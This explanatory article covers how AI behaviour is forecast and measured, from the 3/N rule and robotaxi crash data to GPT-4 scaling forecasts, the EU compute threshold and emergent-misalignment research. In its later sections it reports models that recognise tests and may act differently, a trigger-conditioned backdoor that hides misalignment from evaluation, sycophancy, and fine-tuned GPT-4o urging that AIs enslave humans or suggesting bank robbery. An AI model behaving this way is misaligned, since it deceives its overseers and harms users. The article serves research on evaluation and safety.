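# Predicting versus measuring the behaviour of deployed AI systems

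## What it means to predict or to measure an AI system's behaviour

An AI system's behaviour is what it does once people use it, such as the answers a chatbot gives, the commands a coding agent runs or the way a driverless car takes a junction. A developer can try to predict that behaviour from facts about the system, such as its size, its training data or its internal computations. The developer can also measure it by running the system and counting what happens, first in tests and later in ordinary use. The difference matters most for risks, because a developer can predict a harm before it happens but can sometimes measure it only after people have been hurt.

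The question arises because engineers train these systems instead of writing their rules by hand. In a conventional program, somebody writes each rule. If a bank's software must refuse a withdrawal larger than the balance, some line of code contains that rule, and an auditor can check the line against the specification, the document that states what the program must do. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, has no such lines. It consists of a very large number of numerical weights that together turn an input into an output. Engineers choose how to arrange the weights, which examples to train on and what score to improve. An automatic procedure then repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the score. A company may publish a document about how its chatbot should behave, but that document is a target for the training, and reading it won't show where the chatbot's behaviour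 falls short of it.

Chatbots usually pick each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different days. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that the differences can be subtle or vast. Even someone who knew every input in advance would still need to find out how often each kind of output follows.

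### The basic terms

A behaviour rate is how often a system does a specified thing, per conversation, response or task, on a stated set of inputs. The choice of unit can change the figure greatly. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 responses, and a typical conversation has 20 responses, about one conversation in 50 contains a harmful answer, assuming harmful answers occur independently. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, gives a similar example on its Safety Impact page. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, the rate is half a crash per 100 miles, but one crashed car per 100 miles.

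The inputs matter at least as much. The deployment distribution is the mix of inputs and situations that a system encounters in real use. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs that developers trained or tested a system on and those it later receives. For example, if testers write all their questions to a chatbot in tidy English, there will be a shift as soon as the public starts using it.

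Evaluators also differ in what they can see. With black-box access, they see only inputs and outputs, as any user does. White-box access also lets them read the network's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may change how it behaves. Rao and colleagues mention that some models have detected an evaluation, and that this raises the suspicion that these models act differently in tests than in use.

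### Kinds of evidence, by distance from use

Evidence about a system's behaviour comes from several places, some of them much further from real use than others:

1. Design and scale: how large the network is, and how much data and computation its training takes. Developers know these figures before training ends, and often before it starts.
2. Training data: what the examples contain. Anyone who argues from the data to behaviour has to guess what the network will pick up from it, and how far the lesson will spread to other subjects.
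3. Internals: the weights and activations of the trained network, which take white-box access to read and some method of interpretation to make sense of.
4. Tests: the system's outputs on inputs that an evaluator has chosen. When this happens before release, people in the field call it pre-deployment evaluation.
5. Simulated use: outputs on inputs that imitate the deployment distribution, for instance past conversations that a developer replays with a new model.
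6. Observed use: what the system does with real users, as logs, complaints and incident reports record it. Systematic observation of this sort is post-deployment monitoring.

The list orders evidence by its distance from real use, not by its quality. A well-understood relationship between network size and a behaviour might be a better guide to that behaviour than a careless test. Evidence further down the list is closer to real use but comes later, and evidence from observed use comes only once the public is already exposed.

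The methods in the list don't divide cleanly into predictions and measurements. Suppose a company puts 1,000 medical questions to a chatbot, and doctors judge four of the answers dangerous. The company has measured a 0.4% rate of dangerous answers on those questions. If it applies that rate to the questions patients will ask next week, it is making a prediction, because it is assuming that those questions resemble the tested ones in whatever respects make the chatbot go wrong. Anyone who applies a test result to untested inputs, or uses last month's logs to estimate behaviour in other months, makes the same kind of assumption. Conversely, forecasts from design usually start from measurements of earlier and smaller systems.

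The disagreement is mostly about how far a given measurement generalizes. People who favour monitoring systems in use can cite Rao and colleagues, who drew on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. They write that evaluators mostly work in controlled settings that cannot account for real-world dynamics, and that models have behaved unexpectedly even after the most rigorous testing. The problems they list as surfacing after release include invented facts, flattery of users and security exploits. They also describe monitoring methods as immature, lacking even a common vocabulary. People who want better predictions can answer that some failures are too rare to show up in any practical test and too harmful to wait for.

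### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a system passes all of N tests. Let p be its true failure rate on inputs of that kind. The chance that it passes any one test is 1 − p, and if the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all of them is (1 − p)^N. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean run becomes. The conventional 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

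(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Therefore

p ≈ 3/N

If the true rate were higher than 3/N, at least one failure would have turned up in N trials more than 95% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, who often read reports of operations with no complications and may take them to mean no risk. The rule works well for N above 30. For 99% confidence, the 3 is replaced with 4.6. If there is one failure in the N trials, the 3 becomes about 4.7 at 95% confidence.

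If a company runs 1,000 tests and sees no failures, the upper bound on the system's failure rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If the public then holds 10 million conversations a day with the system, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 failures a day. The test result is consistent with any rate from zero to 0.3%, so the company can't conclude from it that there will be 30,000 failures a day, or that there will be none. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the company would need 30 million tests without a failure, which equals three days of real traffic. Alternatively, it could forecast failures too rare for its sample to show, but this requires extra assumptions.

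### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applies the same formula to cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles of driving in 2013. If each mile is treated as a trial, driverless cars would have to travel 3 divided by 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

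This calculation is lenient because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars must go to estimate the death rate to within 20%. That requires observing about 96 deaths, whatever the rate. If the cars are about as deadly as human drivers, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match that rate. Rarer harms take longer to measure, so safer systems are harder to assess. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot supply enough evidence about deaths and injuries, and that developers would have to find other methods.

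Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. By the company's own comparison, they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, landed in the path of another car and died. That one death raises the distance needed to settle the question from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The figures also don't show how safe the current software is, because they pool all releases to date, or how the cars do on freeways, which the comparison leaves out.

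Waymo's answer to the shortage of miles relies partly on prediction. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put a simulated Waymo into them. It avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This evidence is relevant, and collecting it caused no deaths. But it covers only the kinds of crash that human drivers have, and Kalra and Paddock had already warned that driverless cars might bring new kinds, such as crashes after a cyberattack.

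### What the arithmetic assumes

The 3/N rule assumes that trials are independent, that inputs stay the same between test and use, and that somebody reliably notices the failures. There are already good reasons to doubt each assumption, and the cases in later sections test them in practice.

The formula assumes that trials are independent. A thousand rewordings of one question are closer to a single trial than to a thousand, because a system that can handle the question will probably handle most of the rewordings. An evaluator who puts N = 1,000 into the formula therefore gets a bound that is much too low for questions in general. Every copy of a system also runs the same software, so failures in use can come in clusters, which an average such as failures per mile describes poorly. Understanding AI reports that in early April 2026 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Apollo Go appeared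 to shut down all at once across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and that several crashes seem to have followed.

The effect of missed failures is easier to quantify. If a grader (the person or program that labels each response as a failure or not) catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles, and the 1,000 clean tests are compatible with 60,000 failures a day instead of 30,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask of any trial with no adverse events how thoroughly the investigators looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

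Even crashes take judgement to count. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reviewed the crash reports that robotaxi companies had filed with the US government. The companies had reported even trivial scrapes, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, the researchers judged that only 22% were serious enough for an ordinary driver to have told the police. After this sorting, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, over about 50 million miles. IIHS could not calculate rates for the other companies because they do not publish their mileage. A count of failures is of little use without a count of trials, whether the failures are crashes or complaints about chatbots.

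The assumption that inputs will stay the same is probably the hardest to check in advance. In October 2025, according to Understanding AI, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles got round it safely. A fifth hit a pickup truck in the next lane, and the truck went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Stopping when the system is uncertain is sensible on a city street, so any number of miles driven there without incident would have suggested that the behaviour was safe, without testing it on a freeway.

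Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test itself creates the shift. An evaluator who runs more tests of the same kind will then get a smaller 3/N without learning any more about the failure rate in use. Developers have begun to measure how often models recognise tests.

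## GPT-4's scaling forecasts and the abilities they missed

Before training a language model, a developer can forecast its performance by fitting formulas called scaling laws to the results of smaller training runs. Scaling laws forecast very accurately how well a model will predict text. It is harder to forecast what the model will be able to do with that skill, and harder still to forecast what it will tend to do.

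### Loss as a function of compute

A language model trains by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. For a single token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. The loss is zero if p is 1 and about 0.69 if p is 0.5. Developers average the loss over a long stretch of text kept out of training.

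The average loss falls as developers spend more compute (arithmetic operations) on training, and it usually follows a curve of this form:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the training compute, and a, b and c are constants that researchers estimate from small runs. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody could guess every next word of human writing. If each tenfold increase in compute cuts the first term by 20%, a model with 10,000 times the compute keeps 0.8^4 of that term, or 41%. A developer can therefore calculate the larger model's loss before training it, provided the formula still holds at that scale.

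### What OpenAI predicted

OpenAI made two forecasts of this kind for GPT-4 and described them in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The training run was too large to tune by trial and error, so the company needed methods that behaved the same way at small and large scale.

The first forecast was of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the training data. OpenAI fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without looking at partial results. The final loss was close to the forecast, but OpenAI shows this only in a graph and gives no figure for the error.

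The second forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of programming problems. OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4's solutions would pass. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

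This second method fits a law to the logarithm of the pass rate. Zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI could apply the method only to problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once in many attempts. It therefore cannot predict an ability that small models never show, and a dangerous ability might well be of that kind.

OpenAI also reported a trend that reversed. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one of these tasks, Hindsight Neglect, models must judge whether a bet was worth taking given its odds, regardless of the outcome. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, so extending the trend would have meant predicting a further drop for GPT-4, but GPT-4 did better. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict, and said it planned to register forecasts of various capabilities before future large training runs.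 Outsiders could not repeat the GPT-4 forecasts because the company withheld the model's size, training compute and data.

### Why loss does not settle behaviour

Loss is an average over every kind of text in the sample, and any one behaviour involves only a small part of that text. A model could become much better at arithmetic, or start giving dangerous medical advice, while its average loss barely changed. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on practical tasks.

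Developers also alter a model after pretraining on general text, the stage that the scaling law describes. This post-training teaches the model to follow instructions and to give the sort of answer people prefer. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training can change performance substantially without any change in pretraining compute.

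### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They argued that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. If they were right, a developer might train a larger model and find, without warning, that it could do something dangerous.

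Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability p, its chance of earning the point is p^10.

| Chance that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
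|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

As the model's per-token accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95, its error rate falls steadily, halving twice, and its exact-match score rises from 0.11 to 0.60. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 would answer about one in 1,000 questions correctly, so it would score zero on a 100-question test about 91% of the time. Researchers could easily conclude that it lacked the ability.

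Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump became a gradual improvement. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had catalogued in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. They produced an apparent jump in image-recognition networks too, by giving credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

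This is good evidence that many of the reported jumps were products of the scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that real jumps are impossible, and some of the forecasting problem remains. All-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, since one wrong token can stop a program from running and one wrong digit can send a bank transfer to the wrong account. A forecaster can predict per-token accuracy, which changes smoothly, and convert it to an all-or-nothing score, but the conversion magnifies small errors. For an answer of 100 tokens, a per-token accuracy of 0.99 gives a score of 0.37, and 0.98 gives 0.13. The formula also assumes that tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false.

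Multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast because they depend on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options, a problem Schaeffer and others examined in *Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale* (2024). A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 gets the question right if the other options have 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, but gets it wrong if one of them has 0.4. Forecasting the right answer's probability is therefore not enough to predict the score.

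Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, scored models on two exam-style benchmarks at successive stages of training, using accuracy and two continuous measures of the kind Schaeffer and colleagues recommend. On all three measures, performance began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain threshold. This suggests that loss is a better guide than model size to when an ability will appear, but a forecaster still has to know where the threshold lies, and results from small models that have not reached it may not show this.

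### How well the forecasts do now

Researchers now commonly predict loss from compute, then use an S-shaped curve to predict benchmark score from loss, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often the relation between loss and score is regular enough to extrapolate. They found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend.

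Results on the same task could also differ between research groups. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, followed a clean scaling law in one group's experiments but went up and down in another's, perhaps partly because the groups offered different numbers of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues add that better techniques may overcome these difficulties.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports a more optimistic result, that a simple law predicts benchmark accuracy well directly from training compute. The two findings are compatible if the law depends on keeping the rest of the training recipe fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) supports this reading, citing evidence that loss tracks capability across changes of scale and even of architecture, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. A developer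 planning a larger version of its own model can often meet that condition, but a regulator comparing models from different companies can't.

Newer methods drop the assumption of a simple curve or try to get more information out of small models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to forecast a model's accuracy from its earlier results. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a conventional S-shaped law. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives small models hints on questions that are too hard for them, fits a law to both compute and the amount of help, and uses that law to predict a large model's score without hints. This addresses the gap in OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, where a score of zero gave no information. An error of two points is small for a mathematics test, but a forecast with that error would be useless for a harmful behaviour that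 should occur in fewer than one response in 1,000.

### Predicting success task by task

A benchmark score also doesn't show which questions a model will get right. To forecast that, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes questions and models on the same 18 scales. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as natural science, and other sources of difficulty such as the volume of work. For each question, GPT-4o follows written rubrics to rate the demand on each scale, from 0 to 5 or more. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

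One 14-billion-parameter reasoning model had ability levels of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, demands levels of 2, 1 and 0 in the same abilities, so the model should do well, and it got 90.5% right. Questions from the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, demand levels around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model got 13.3% right. Both benchmarks supposedly test mathematical reasoning, but an average of the two scores would not have described the model's performance on either.

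Zhou and colleagues then trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models, using 16,108 rated questions. They scored the predictors by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, as does assigning every question the model's average score. The weighted average was 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. In their 2025 preprint, they report that the drop on new benchmarks was mainly in reasoning models, and attribute it partly to a shortage of very hard questions. On its *ADeLe* web page, Microsoft claims an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. In the paper, 0.88 is the AUROC of GPT-4o's predictor, not its accuracy, and it was measured on familiar kinds of question, which are easier to predict.

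The method is useful for deciding which questions to trust a model with. However, it extends measurements to new questions by starting from thousands of test results for the same model, so a developer can't apply it to a model that doesn't exist yet.

### The EU's compute threshold

Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act uses design alone to predict a general-purpose model's capabilities. It presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Act then classifies the model as posing systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, assess its risks and meet further duties after release. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), the operations counted include those used for pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning.

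Anyone who knows a model's size and how much data it was trained on can estimate its training compute with a common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per training token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold.

Much of the case for the threshold is practical. A developer can calculate compute before training, when there is no model to test, and compute broadly correlates with capability. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call it the most concrete of the Act's ways of identifying such models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports using compute to select models for closer scrutiny, but calls it a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect guide to risk.

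*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) calls thresholds such as 10^25 operations arbitrary and lacking in scientific grounding. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that a protein-design model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold, should still count as a systemic risk. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission designate such a model on other grounds. The Commission can also change the threshold and add benchmarks, as *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes.

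Forecasts based on training compute also leave out the effort users later put into getting an answer. If a model solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. An attacker who can recognise a working answer can therefore get much more from the model than a single-attempt test suggests.

These objections are serious if the threshold is meant to identify dangerous models. They are weaker if it only determines which models must be tested, because the tests can correct a false alarm. But a model that the threshold wrongly excludes, as it allegedly does ESM3, doesn't have to be tested unless the Commission steps in.

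### Capability and propensity

Researchers can infer a fair amount about a model's capability, meaning what it can do, from its scale and architecture. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on model size, while logical and quantitative reasoning improved most in models trained to reason at length before answering. Among the largest models in two of the families they tested, extra parameters added little. A lack of capability also limits some risks, since a model that can't write working malware won't supply it, even if it doesn't refuse the request.

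Propensity is what a model tends to do among the things it can do, and the rate of a behaviour depends on both ability and propensity. A developer who knows that a model can write malware still doesn't know how often it will comply when asked. Zhou and colleagues' scales don't cover propensities, which they left for other researchers to add. Training data and post-training can both shift propensities in surprising ways.

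GPT-4 shows that a model's propensities can change while its capabilities stay about the same. OpenAI compared the model before and after post-training on human feedback. On average, the two versions did equally well on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI used, but the later version was more factual and kept closer to the behaviour OpenAI wanted. Both had the same architecture and came from the same pretraining run, so a forecast based only on those facts would have been the same for both.

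## Predicting from training data and the discovery of emergent misalignment

Developers who want to predict how post-training will change a model can read the examples they plan to train it on. The natural prediction, that the model will learn to do what the examples show and otherwise stay much the same, can be badly wrong. Researchers discovered this by accident in 2025, when a chatbot they had trained to write insecure code also began to tell people that AI should rule the world.

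### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues made the discovery after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes the data as 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with a reply that contained vulnerable code. The requests did not ask for vulnerabilities. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Betley was working on an unrelated experiment when he happened to ask the model about its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what people want from it.

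Researchers exposed the problem by asking the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that when a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts, the model replied that AIs are inherently superior to humans and should enslave them. Betley and colleagues used the term emergent misalignment for this effect, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in areas the training didn't cover.

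The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original study found a rate of 20% on eight questions but 6% on 48 pre-registered questions. The original researchers had picked the eight afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour, so the 20% figure is a poor guide to how the model would answer questions in general.

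*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two of the controls. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for harmless educational purposes. The apparent intent behind the code seems to have mattered more than the flaws themselves. A developer who scanned the training data for security flaws would have found them in both sets of insecure code and had no reason to expect such different results.

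In another variant, the team trained models to write insecure code only when the user's text contained a particular trigger. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, these models behaved normally without the trigger and became strongly misaligned with it. A pre-deployment evaluation that did not include the trigger would not have detected the misalignment.

Before publishing, the team also asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various results were, The Decoder reports. Such ratings test foresight less well than probabilities that experts write down before an experiment, because people who have seen a result have to imagine what they would have expected. But nobody on the team had predicted the effect, and it surprised them.

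### What had changed inside the model

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and found that other data could cause it too. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, and each set produced more misalignment than the insecure code did. When a user needed money quickly, a model fine-tuned only on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause misalignment.

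To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into many separate features. Researchers can often label a feature by reading the texts that activate it. This one had 2.1 million features, and the team searched them as follows:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They kept the top 1,000.
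2. They steered the model with each of these features, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes. They wanted features that made the original GPT-4o misaligned when added, and made the misaligned models behave better when subtracted, with no more than 10% of the answers becoming incoherent. They settled on the ten strongest.
3. They read the texts that activated those ten features most. The one with the most control over misalignment responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

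The steering step matters because a feature can rise alongside bad behaviour without causing it. Here, strengthening the feature increased the bad behaviour, and weakening the feature reduced it.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a villainous character because that makes bad advice more likely, and this strengthens the character's other habits too. The team also trained a reasoning model by rewarding it for wrong answers, without showing it any examples, and it too became misaligned. Its chain of thought sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. *Follow the Gradient* cites later work in which models fine-tuned on different bad data converged on a similar internal direction, apparently because becoming generally bad is a more stable way to fit the data than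 learning one narrow fault.

The OpenAI team then checked whether the toxic persona feature could reveal misalignment that their tests missed. They trained separate models on 6,000 examples each and varied the share of bad examples. The tests began to detect misalignment when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. The feature's activation had already risen substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, though the models still scored 0% for misalignment at that level.

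This is good evidence that a model's internals can change at a lower share of bad data than its behaviour does, but the comparison is between shares of bad data, not points in time. The models with 5% bad data had finished training, and tests found nothing wrong with them. Someone who saw only the rise in the feature couldn't have known whether it was an early warning or a false alarm. It looks like a warning because models trained with a higher share of bad data did misbehave.

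### Persona vectors

Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, come closer to a real forecast because developers can use them before any fine-tuning. Researchers first choose a trait, such as evil or sycophancy (flattering users instead of being straight with them). They prompt the model to show the trait, then prompt it to suppress the trait, and record the activations both times. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

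v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

The projection of an activation a onto this vector is a·v/|v|, which measures how far a lies in the direction of the trait. To assess a training set, researchers average the projections of its responses and subtract the average for the responses the model itself would have given. They call the result the projection difference. If it is large for "evil", training on the data should make the model more evil. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that this metric strongly predicts how a model's behaviour will shift after training.

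According to The Decoder, the method also found examples in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, that promote evil, sycophancy or invented facts without looking obviously problematic. Such a metric lets a developer rank data sets by risk, but it doesn't estimate how often the trained model will misbehave in use.

Later work supports the idea that the relevant directions exist long before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors form early in pretraining and that these early vectors still steer the finished model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that models' activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning predicted how aligned their answers would be afterwards.

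### Subliminal learning

People who read the training data can see that insecure code is insecure, but they cannot see the trait being passed on in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love cats, then fine-tune a "student" model on the teacher's responses to unrelated requests, such as requests to continue a sequence of numbers. The student then shows the same love of cats when asked about animals. This happens most consistently when teacher and student come from the same original model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes the patterns in such data as invisible to human inspection.

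Mengru Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to detect these traits before training. They built data sets that were meant to shift a model's preferences towards pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the UK, after human and automated screening had removed anything that seemed related to the target. A keyword search and a reading by GPT-4o both predicted a rate of 0% for all four. The team's own method averages a model's activations over the training data, then adds this average to the activations of the untrained model while it answers questions such as "What is your favourite animal?" The forecast is how often the target comes up. The results for one model, Qwen3-14B, were mixed:

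| Target | Rate before training | Forecast | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan was in the right direction, but it suggested a mild preference when the actual one was almost total. The forecast for New York was in the wrong direction. The team also tried a range of strengths for the added average and selected the best result. This probably overstates the method's accuracy, since a developer who doesn't yet know the outcome can't tell which result is best.

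Knowing where the data came from may be more useful than reading it. Examples written by another version of the same model are a reason for caution, even if they are only numbers. But the training method also matters. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA sizes and disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. The same data could therefore pass on a trait in one training run and not in another.

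### Replications and failures to replicate

Other researchers have replicated emergent misalignment, but it is less consistent than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein found it again in GPT-4o. They also trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, with two runs each, and asked the models to complete 240 sentences on neutral topics such as what they would do after a betrayal. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were reliably worse after training on insecure code. Three others were worse in one run but not the other.

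They also tested the models at intervals during training. Misalignment appeared late, after the models had learned most of what they could from the code examples. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. To know when to stop, though, a developer needs a test that detects the misalignment.

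Some of the variation comes from how answers are graded. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers with different grading models and cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on odd but harmless data. Of its coherent answers, 5.9% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on toilet-related themes. Part of the effect in other studies may therefore come from the data being unusual rather than malicious. The comparison with secure code doesn't fully rule this out, because secure code is probably less unusual than insecure code.

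Evidence about repairing misaligned models has also changed. The OpenAI team reported that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore GPT-4o's behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found similarly quick recoveries but attributed them largely to differences in response length. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) used 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to repair GPT-4o. The repaired model gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test, but it was still substantially misaligned on two of the eight questions when the prompt contained coding instructions like those in the original training.

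Good behaviour before fine-tuning does not seem to protect a model either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pretraining data. Some were much less misaligned than others at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models that started better aligned deteriorated more.

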